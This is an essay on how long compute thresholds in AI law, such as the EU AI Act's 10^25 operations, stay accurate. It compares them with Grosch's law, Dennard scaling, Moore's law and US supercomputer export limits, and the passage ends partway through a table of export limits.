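# How long compute thresholds in AI law stay accurate: evidence from past computing regularities

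## What compute thresholds are and what they assume

Several AI laws place special duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. These duties can include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft. Legislators fix the number once, but the methods that turn operations into capable models keep changing, so the threshold may stop covering the right models. Engineers and officials have long trusted regularities in computing, from mainframe prices to chip speeds, and many of these held for years before they drifted or failed.

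The main lines are:

- 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk;
- 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, a state law on the largest models;
- 10^26 operations in US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, no longer in force.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the American order as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so the two American thresholds are ten times higher than the European one.

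### What the number counts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for speed, in operations per second, but legal thresholds use the total count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. One A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week.

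The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Post-training then makes the model usable. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, including any long reasoning before an answer.

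Experts disagree about which stages of development should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. They argued that the known regularities describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total (up to about 14% in a large case), and that recounting would be a burden because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also accepted that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Leaving it out is therefore simpler, but ignores a stage that can greatly improve a model while adding little to the count. The AI Act counts post-training as well. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate models after training, points out that no existing threshold counts inference.

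For pretraining, anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of data can estimate the count:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting the operations needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It traces the error back through each layer and finds the adjustment for each parameter, and each of these steps takes about 2N operations. The two passes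 together take about 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. Then C = 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24, just under the European line. Two trillion more tokens would bring it to 1.02 × 10^25 and put it over. Someone who knew nothing about the model but had the records of the chips could reach the same figure from the other side: 9 × 10^24 operations are what roughly 12,000 A100s do in ten weeks if they reach 40% of their top speed. (Real runs always fall short of the top speed.)

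The formula is an approximation. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it, which Kaplan and colleagues treat as small unless the text the model processes at once is very long relative to the model's width. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those parameters. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. These details can matter a good deal to a developer who plans to stop just below a threshold, though not much for a model a hundred times above or below it.

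### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worry about harm, which nobody can measure before it happens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Compute is very easy to measure but is a poor proxy for what deserves scrutiny.

Compute can be counted as a single number, and two engineers with the same records should get about the same result. Loss, a model's average error in predicting text, is a better measure of what a model has learned but is hard to compare between companies. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Davidmanheim (2026) objected the same day, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that a naive comparison would be misleading because Anthropic,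 a rival developer, cuts text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better.

Developers also know the count, roughly, before training starts. A large run ties up thousands of chips for weeks, so companies settle the size of the model (N) and the amount of data (D) beforehand, and can estimate the count from these using C = 6ND. A regulator can therefore require precautions during the run itself, such as protection against theft of the half-trained model, whereas test results arrive too late to trigger them.

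Compute thresholds also track cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final pretraining run, not salaries or experiments. A threshold at that level excludes universities and small firms without a written exemption. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold applies to smaller developers every year.

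Outsiders can, in principle, check a developer's compute count. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many ran and for how long, so it can confirm a total without seeing the training data or the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it compared all rely on figures that developers report, with no independent technical means of checking whether a figure is right or whether a developer has disclosed every run.

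Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A company can lower its model's benchmark score to stay under a threshold without changing much else, but cutting training compute produces a weaker model unless the company's methods improve. Heim and Koessler regard better methods as ordinary progress, not evasion. That seems fair to developers, but either way a strong model can fall below the compute threshold.

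### The chain from operations to risk

A compute threshold assumes that compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, set out this reasoning and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of the three correlations is perfect. The three predictions also rest on very different kinds of evidence.

The link between compute and loss is an empirical regularity that fits the data well. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as compute grows across eight orders of magnitude. The curve holds only if the developer has enough data and chooses a sensible model size for the compute budget. A badly planned run can use 10^25 operations and finish with a loss that a competent team would reach with far fewer. Researchers have not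 agreed on why the curve has this shape, and five years later *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treated the question as open. Without a good theory to predict where the curve should stop working, engineers find out only when it does.

Loss predicts capability more loosely. Models with lower loss usually do better on tests of knowledge and skill, but individual skills can appear suddenly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Early versions scored close to zero, and the scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, and that a finer scale would show steady improvement. They may be right, but the problem remains for regulators, because what matters about an attack on a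 computer network is whether it works. Even Pachocki, who thinks loss is the thing to watch, expects further transformative capabilities at the next levels of loss and admits not knowing what they will be.

This second link has a larger gap. Loss describes the model as it stands after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss excellent for forecasting a model's strength at that point and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures for four OpenAI models show the size of the gap. They come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article. The last column is an index of general capability, on which higher is better.

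| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores below o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses and differ less in score, at 130, 133 and 140. The regularity is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing models only when their post-training is similar.

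The last link, from capability to risk, is mostly judgement, and nobody has fitted a curve of harm against capability. Heim and Koessler say risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a system, how competent they are, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes, which would lower risk, and Heim and Koessler see no data showing whether this outweighs the risk added by greater capability.

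Policymakers still have to choose where to set the threshold. Most risks vary continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, but a threshold makes a single cut. The reasoning behind compute thresholds gives no grounds for choosing 10^25 operations over 10^26. The EU chose the first and the US the second, though both were considering much the same models.

### Drift, break and substitution

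*Drift* is a gradual change in how much compute a given capability needs. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^25 operations because a model needs about that much training compute before it can find serious flaws in banking software unaided. If better methods then halve the requirement every year, 1.25 × 10^24 operations are enough after three years, and the threshold is eight times too high. The curve relating compute to capability has kept its shape but shifted toward less compute. A regulator who knew the rate could schedule corrections years in advance.

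A *break* is a change in the slope or form of a regularity, after which the old formula no longer predicts accurately. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute has cut loss by 10%. A model at 10^25 had a loss of 2.0, so officials expect 1.8 at 10^26. Then a new design cuts loss by 20% for the same increase, and the model at 10^26 has a loss of 1.6, which officials had not expected before 10^27. Their plans for the next few years are now wrong, and they cannot use the past trend to correct the forecast.

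Breaks in the relation between loss and compute are hard to identify from outside a company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, covers the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Since early 2026, loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't establish that the relation between loss and compute changed, because a sudden large increase in compute would produce a similar acceleration under the old relation.

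*Substitution* means that capability comes from an input that the legal measure does not count. For example, one company might train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and have it answer immediately, while another trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and lets it reason for an hour about each hard question. If the two models perform equally well, a threshold of 10^25 covers only the first. Lowering the threshold is a natural remedy for drift, but it works less well for substitution, because the second company can let its model reason even longer without adding to the operations counted.

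Whether a technique counts as substitution depends on the statute. A law that measures only pretraining excludes the compute used for reinforcement learning, while the AI Act includes it as training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, among the ways around a threshold.

These failures lead to two kinds of mistake: *under-inclusion*, where a rule misses models that legislators wanted to cover, and *over-inclusion*, where it covers models they did not. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, a developer would have no obligations to the regulator for a model trained with 4 × 10^24, even if the model could plan and carry out a break-in at a power company. Once compute has become cheap, a furniture chain that trains a general assistant with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to file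 a systemic-risk assessment, even though the model is weaker than anything the legislators had in mind.

According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 training operations and so fall below the threshold in California's law. Meanwhile, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would leave more of the efficient, capable models below it. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted these opposing pressures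 and concluded that it is not obvious whether a threshold should move up or down.

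## Grosch's law, Dennard scaling and Moore's law

Computer buyers and chip makers relied on regularities in hardware for decades before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model. Grosch's law, which linked a computer's power to its price, stopped being a useful guide once cheap small computers spread in the 1970s and 1980s. Dennard scaling, which linked the size of a transistor (the basic switch in a chip) to its speed and heat, ended in the mid-2000s. Moore's law, which describes how the number of components on a chip grows over time, has outlasted both, though ordinary programs gain much less from it than they once did.

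### Grosch's law

Herb Grosch, an American computing pioneer, proposed in 1953 that a calculation becomes ten times cheaper only on a machine that is a hundred times as fast. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), a post on a blog about computing data, reprints Grosch's own illustration. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents. A large computer did a million of them in an hour for $400, which comes to 25 for a cent, or a hundredth of the price. The usual statement of the rule puts power in terms of price:

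power = a × price²

Power here means operations per second, price can be the purchase price or the rent, and a is a constant that depends on the technology of the time. Suppose a machine that rents for $10,000 a month does 50,000 operations a second. By Grosch's law, a machine that rents for $20,000 does 200,000. A firm that needs 200,000 operations a second can rent four small machines for $40,000 a month or one large one for $20,000. A machine that rents for $100,000 would have a hundred times the power of the $10,000 machine, and each operation would cost a tenth as much.

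The rule had little data behind it until Kenneth Knight of Stanford tested it in two articles. He rated each computer in operations per second, once for a typical mix of scientific work and once for commercial work, and compared these ratings with how many seconds of machine time a dollar would rent. The first article covered 225 computers from 1944 to 1963, and the second, Knight (1968), covered 111 introduced between 1962 and 1966. Both fitted an equation with separate terms for how price rose with power among machines of the same period and how far that price curve shifted from year to year.

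If Grosch was right, price should be proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.5. Knight found exponents of 0.519 for scientific work and 0.459 for commercial work in 1950–62, and 0.322 and 0.404 in 1962–66. (The text of his 1968 article swaps the two 1962–66 exponents.) Dividing 1 by each figure gives the exponent on price, which should be 2 under Grosch's law. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted the same data with modern methods, using machines up to 1961 for the earlier period.

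| Period | Type of work | Knight's exponent | Shape of Code's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–62 | Scientific | 1.9 | 3.56 |
| 1950–62 | Commercial | 2.2 | 2.38 |
| 1962–66 | Scientific | 3.1 | about 2.9 |
| 1962–66 | Commercial | 2.5 | about 2.9 |

The two fits differ widely for early scientific work, and nobody seems to have explained why. They roughly agree for the later machines, but Knight concluded that the data supported Grosch's law, while Shape of Code concluded that the law had broken down by 1963. Both readings are defensible. The law could guide a manager choosing between one big computer and several small ones as long as the exponent was above 1, but predicting a machine's power from its price required the exponent's exact value, which had changed.

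Grosch's law could be far off, as two 1965 models of IBM's System/360 show. In Knight's data, a dollar rented 73 seconds on the small Model 30 and 12 seconds on the large Model 75, so the Model 75 cost about six times as much per second. Grosch's law predicts that it would be 38 times as powerful, but Knight rated it 84 times as powerful for commercial work and about 450 times as powerful for scientific work.

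There are other reasons to doubt that the square was ever a fact about engineering. Knight's earlier fit left out machines that lagged far behind the technology of their year, which reduced the scatter in the remaining points. Shape of Code found that fits to single years do not come close to the law. The law also failed for IBM's Stretch, the most powerful computer of 1961, which delivered fewer operations per dollar than smaller machines. Makers who believed in Grosch's law may have priced their computers by it, in which case the regressions partly measured pricing policy. *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems*, a 1979 econometric study, called single measures of this kind "so oversimplified as to be meaningless".

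Buyers relied on Grosch's law anyway. *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* (King, 1984) describes how companies moved their computing into one central department from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, with the law as a main economic argument for doing so. Accounting departments, which usually had the first computer, could use it to keep other departments from buying their own. Until the late 1970s, nearly everyone who wrote on the question agreed that centralising saved money.

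The rule also came close to shaping regulation. The US Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into computing and communications in 1966, and people began to ask whether the government should regulate computing as a public utility, like electricity. The case for doing so depends on economies of scale, because an industry in which the largest producer is always cheapest tends toward monopoly. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, examined nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms and inferred the most efficient size from the sizes the firms used. The results suggested that even the largest machine on the market might be smaller than the most efficient size. Selwyn advised policymakers to remove barriers to sharing large systems, but thought utility status was justified only if sharing cost less than it saved. If Congress had written a computing-utility law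 based on that evidence, the law would have been out of date within about ten years.

Minicomputers undid the economic argument. They had less power than a mainframe (the large central computer), but they could do many of its smaller jobs at a much lower price. Departments could also buy one in pieces, each cheap enough to escape review by top management. Later, makers of microprocessors, which put a complete processor on one chip, could spread the cost of a design over a huge number of identical copies, which no mainframe maker could do. By 1980, according to King, a small system with a hard disk, a terminal and a printer cost less than $6,000. King also cites an estimate that hardware cost seven times as much as software in 1955, and a forecast that software would cost nine times as much as hardware by 1985. By then, even a correct law about hardware prices would have described only a small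 part of the cost of computing.

Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, sorted computers into families by size and power and found that Grosch's law seemed to hold within each family but not between families. Kleinrock (1985), in *Distributed Systems*, reproduces Ein-Dor's chart of cost against speed, measured in millions of instructions per second. Across all computers, the cost per unit of speed rises with the size of the machine, the opposite of Grosch's law, but within a family such as supercomputers it falls. Ein-Dor therefore advised buyers to find the family with the smallest machines that could do the job, then buy the biggest machine in that family.

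Later work disagreed about how much of the law still held. A comment on Ein-Dor's article found that the slope differed between classes of computer. *Economies of scale in computing*, published in 1987, found no economies of scale, with twice the money buying twice the power. Grosch defended the law in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, arguing that a cheap desktop processor is useless until the buyer adds disks, memory, printers and software, and that cost again rises with the square root of power once these are included. That may have been true of complete systems in the early days of small computers. But by 1991, consultants quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Firms Are Downsizing Computers* saw no economic benefit in sharing a central machine for many tasks, and thought the all-purpose "computer utility" might be finished.

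Shape of Code notes that public data after the 1960s are too sparse to show whether mainframes and minicomputers kept their economies of scale, and that people stopped asking once microprocessors had displaced both in the early 1990s.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor in every dimension at once. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through a channel beneath it. A thin layer of insulator separates the gate from the channel. Dennard and his colleagues divided the length, the width, the insulator's thickness and the voltage by the same factor, k, and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the device works as before.

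The rest follows by multiplication. Capacitance in the table is the charge the gate stores per volt. The circuit has to move that charge every time the transistor switches.

| Quantity | How it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | gate area ÷ insulator thickness = (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) | 1/k |
| Current | (width ÷ length) × voltage² ÷ thickness = 1 × (1/k²) × k | 1/k |
| Switching time | capacitance × voltage ÷ current = (1/k) × (1/k) ÷ (1/k) | 1/k |
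| Clock speed | 1 ÷ switching time | k |
| Power per transistor | capacitance × voltage² × clock speed = (1/k) × (1/k²) × k | 1/k² |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 1 ÷ area of each | k² |
| Power per square millimetre | (1/k²) × k² | 1 |

With k = 1.4, roughly one generation of chips, each transistor takes up half the area, switches 40% faster and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors without getting hotter, but only if the voltage falls as the transistors shrink. If the voltage stays the same and the clock speed still rises by a factor of k, power per transistor stays at (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles.

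Chipmakers followed Dennard's scaling rules only loosely. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through most of the 1980s so that new chips would work with old ones, and accepted more heat as a result. From the early 1990s they lowered the voltage with each generation. Intel's main desktop processor ran at 25 million cycles a second (25 MHz) in 1989 and at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) at the end of 2004. Software companies came to depend on these speed increases, because a program that was too slow one year would run acceptably on the next year's processor without changes to its code.

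Leakage current ended Dennard scaling. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but some current still flows below that threshold. This current falls tenfold for every 60 millivolts or so at best, and for every 80 to 100 millivolts in typical chips. The figure depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller does not improve it. But when designers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. At 90 millivolts per tenfold drop, lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.27 volts increases the current through a switched-off transistor a hundredfold, which produces a lot of heat on a chip with a hundred million transistors. Electrons also leaked by tunnelling through the gate insulator, which was only about five atoms thick by the early 2000s.

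Dennard's group noted in 1974 that the current that flows through a transistor below its threshold voltage does not scale with the rest. This current was too small to matter for thirty years, but once it did, chipmakers stopped lowering the operating voltage, which settled at around one volt. They could still fit more transistors on a chip, but could no longer run all of them faster without overheating it. Intel had hoped to take its Pentium 4 design to about 10 GHz, but in 2004 it cancelled the successor and turned to chips with more than one processor, or core. Two decades later most desktop processors still have base speeds of around 3 to 4 GHz, with short bursts nearer 6.

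The move to multiple cores follows from the formula for power, which is proportional to clock speed and to the square of voltage. A lower clock speed also allows a lower voltage. If a designer cuts both by 20%, a core uses 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51 of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and can do 1.6 times as much work. As a rule of thumb, doubling the area of a single core makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. Extra resources therefore bring diminishing returns within a single core, whereas Grosch found increasing returns among whole computers.

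The catch is that the work has to divide. Kleinrock sets out the limit that the computer designer Gene Amdahl had pointed out. If a fraction f of a job must run one step after another, P processors can speed it up by at most

P ÷ (fP + 1 − f)

If a tenth of a job must run serially (f = 0.1), the job runs 6.4 times as fast on 16 processors as on one. No number of processors can make it more than 10 times as fast. A word processor or a tax program may gain very little from extra cores.

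This limit affects neural network training much less, because most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of the multiplications can happen at the same time. Chip makers therefore built accelerators, which trade the flexibility of an ordinary processor for a very large number of simple arithmetic units. The A100 AI chip runs at about 1.4 GHz, well under half the clock speed of a Pentium 4 from 2004, but it performs 312 trillion operations a second because it does some 220,000 in every cycle.

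### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, explained in a 1965 article that putting more components on a chip lowered the cost of each, until defects ruined too many chips. He observed that the number of components per chip that minimized this cost had been doubling every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975.

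In 1975 Moore examined what had driven the growth and revised the rate to a doubling every two years. *Moore's law*, an archived encyclopedia entry, lists the causes he gave: larger chips, finer features, and "circuit and device cleverness", which meant packing components together with less wasted space. Moore expected little more from the last of these because designers had already removed most of the wasted space. For a regulator, this is the ideal way for a trend to change, because Moore had separated the trend into its causes, saw that one was running out, and adjusted the forecast in advance.

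The same entry attributes the version most people remember, a doubling every 18 months, to Moore's Intel colleague David House. House was predicting chip performance, so he combined the growing number of transistors with their growing speed. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 32, while doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 100.

While Dennard scaling held, few people needed to distinguish the two versions of Moore's law. Smaller transistors were also faster, so the number of components and the speed of programs rose together, and "Moore's law" came to mean both. After about 2005, they no longer rose together. The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors and the A100 of 2020 has 54 billion, about 430 times as many. The A100 is also about seven times larger, so transistors per square millimetre rose about 60-fold, doubling roughly every two and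 a half years. Over the same period, the speed of an ordinary program that runs on one core rose by far less than 430 times, though a program that could use thousands of arithmetic units at once might have gained more.

Transistor counts grew fairly steadily before and after 2005, but after that year more transistors no longer made existing software run faster unless its task could be split up and someone rewrote it. Economists had already encountered the difference between a computer's components and its performance. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus measured what computers could do instead of what they contained, and found that prices had fallen markedly faster than official statistics showed.

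The rate may have been so steady partly because the industry planned around it. From the 1990s until 2016, chip makers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that listed what each equipment company had to deliver and when. Firms expected to lose their customers if they fell behind the doubling. In that sense Moore's law was partly a target, and Grosch's law may similarly have been partly a pricing policy.

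Moore's law also helped end Grosch's law. *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (2007) argues that growing transistor density was the main cause of the rise and fall of computer classes after the first microprocessor appeared in 1971. New, cheaper classes started out weak, improved faster than the established ones and eventually took over their work. A manager could not have predicted this by comparing only the mainframes on sale in a given year.

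### How far the comparison with AI scaling laws holds

Moore's law describes a trend over time, not what a buyer gets for spending twice as much in the same year. A language-model scaling law links training resources to loss and does not depend on the date. The end of Moore's law would therefore not by itself weaken the link between compute and capability. If chips stopped improving, a training run of 10^25 operations would stop getting cheaper and new developers would cross the European threshold more slowly, but a model trained with that much compute would be as capable as before.

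Grosch's law is a closer comparison, because it relates an input to an output at a given time. Knight's equation also distinguishes drift, measured by the yearly shift, from a break, which is a change in the exponent. Both happened in the 1960s. The exponent rose, and between 1962 and 1966 the rent for a machine of given scientific power fell by nearly two-thirds. A 1962 law that defined a "large computer" by its operations per second would have applied to much cheaper machines four years later, as fixed compute thresholds now do.

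But sellers choose their prices. IBM could make Grosch's law come true by setting its rental prices to match, and chip companies could keep Moore's law going by investing on schedule. An AI company can decide how much compute to buy, but not what loss that compute will produce. An AI scaling law is therefore less likely to be self-fulfilling, which makes it better evidence about the world, but it also lacks the support that planning gave Moore's law.

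Dennard scaling also differs in that it was derived from physics under explicit assumptions. Engineers therefore knew decades ahead which assumption would fail, and misjudged only when it would happen. The scaling laws for language models have no agreed theory behind them, so nobody can examine their assumptions and identify which one will fail, as engineers did with the assumption about leakage.

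The risk of accurately measuring the wrong thing does carry over to compute thresholds. A 2004 rule covering every processor above 3 GHz would have been easy to check and sensible at the time. Today it would cover an old Pentium 4 and exempt the A100, which does thousands of times more arithmetic, even if every clock speed were reported correctly. American officials who limited exports of fast computers faced a real version of this problem. A count of training operations can become misleading in the same way if developers substitute something else for those operations, however carefully they count.

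Ein-Dor's result also applies to compute thresholds. Grosch's law was a reliable guide for buyers comparing machines of one kind, but not for buyers comparing different kinds. Pretraining loss is also unreliable across different kinds of models, as the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o showed. A compute threshold has to rank models of every kind on one scale, including kinds that did not exist when legislators chose the number.

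The lifetimes of the hardware rules are a much weaker guide. Grosch's law was useful to buyers for about 20 years and Dennard scaling to chip designers for about 30, while Moore's law has lasted for 60 with one official change of rate. Averaging these lifetimes would not tell a legislator how long a compute threshold will stay accurate, because each rule depended on something different. Grosch's law depended on the prices of rival machines, Dennard scaling on how electrons behave in a very thin insulator, and Moore's law on how much the industry was willing to invest.

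## United States limits on exporting fast computers

The closest legal precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on exporting fast computers. From the early 1990s, companies needed a government licence to sell computers above a set speed to certain countries. Officials raised the limit from 195 million operations a second in 1991 to 190 billion in 2002, and stopped using that measure in 2006. The limit applied to a machine's speed, while an AI threshold applies to a total count of operations, but both use an amount of arithmetic as a stand-in for danger.

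### Purpose and measure

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, describes a policy whose purpose barely changed after the 1940s. The policy was meant to keep potential adversaries from using Western computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes, find submarines and, later, develop conventional weapons such as stealth aircraft. This is difficult because the same computer can have civilian and military uses, such as forecasting the weather for farmers and for a bombing raid.

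Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed permission to sell almost any computer to a communist country. This became unworkable once manufacturers around the world were selling millions of personal computers through many dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department exempted the first of these machines from the requirement, including IBM's PC-XT. From then on, officials had to decide how to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers.

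The early limits went out of date quickly. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan, the two main makers, controlled about ten of the fastest models by name. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a general threshold of 160 million floating-point operations a second, the theoretical peak of the 1976 Cray-1. The two governments settled on 195 million theoretical operations a second in 1991. In early 1993 a Silicon Graphics employee complained to President Clinton, who was visiting the company, that its workstations exceeded the limit. The administration then sought to raise the limit to 2,000 million, but Japan would accept only 1,500 million, which took effect in February 1994.

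The unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and the formula behind it was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). For a single processor, the rating was

R × (1/3 + L/96)

Here R is the number of operations the processor could in theory do each second, in millions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it worked on; longer numbers carry more digits of precision. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. If several processors shared one memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75%. Eight processors of 2,000 MTOPS each, sharing one memory, were therefore rated at 2,000 + 7 × 1,500 = 12,500 MTOPS. An official could calculate the rating from the hardware specification without running a program, but it did not measure how quickly the machine would do any real job.

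### Where a workable limit can lie

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit makes sense only if three premises hold: some important military uses require fast computers, some hostile country could put such computers to those uses if it got them, and governments can control who gets them. The second premise is a matter for intelligence agencies. The other two give a lower and an upper bound for the limit, both in MTOPS.

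The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control. Governments can easily track a Cray, which costs millions of dollars and has a few dozen buyers, but they cannot track personal computers. For machines in between, the study considered size, number sold, sales channels, and whether a buyer could add processors later. It assumed that a new model stayed controllable for two years, but noted that one year might be more accurate for some. If a hostile country could build a faster machine itself, that machine's speed became the lower bound. The study put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

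To find the upper bound, the researchers asked engineers in military programmes for the smallest computer on which they could usefully do each job, then looked up its rating. A limit must be below the rating needed for the least demanding of the feared uses that are still out of reach. One group of these uses needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS and included designing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another needed at least about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting. A limit between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS therefore passed the test in 1995.

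By then, the controls no longer covered most of the uses that had first justified them. Many of the about 600 research and testing applications in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. A country could already design a working nuclear weapon using computers whose export nobody could control. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) mention in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

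The range between the bounds also tends to close. The lower bound rises as chips improve, while each known use needs less computing as algorithms and software improve. Only new and more demanding uses can keep the range from closing. Goodman and colleagues forecast that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They advised the government to recalculate both bounds at least once a year, because few detailed projections were likely to stay accurate much longer than that.

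Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* found the controls still viable but much weaker. There were many military applications, but it was hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that would be badly impaired without a computer that governments could still control.

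### The limit from 1996 to 2002

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for a policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration put the policy into force with its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), which sorted every country into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Fastest computer sold without an individual licence, 1996 |
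|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, Argentina | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, the Middle East | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Sales generally refused |

Officials chose the limit of 7,000 because they expected computers of that speed to be widely available within two years, and because they saw a significant number of strategic uses for computers rated at 10,000 or more. This closely follows the Stanford study's reasoning. The military limit of 2,000 departs from it, because the study had judged that exports of machines twice as fast could not be controlled. The military limit can be defended as a way to trigger reviews of individual sales, which the government also wanted to track.

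The Bureau of Export Administration designed the policy to stay effective for 18 to 24 months. It first raised the Tier 3 limit three and a half years later, in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), and four more increases followed within 31 months.

| In force from | Civilian limit, Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military limit, Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
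| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
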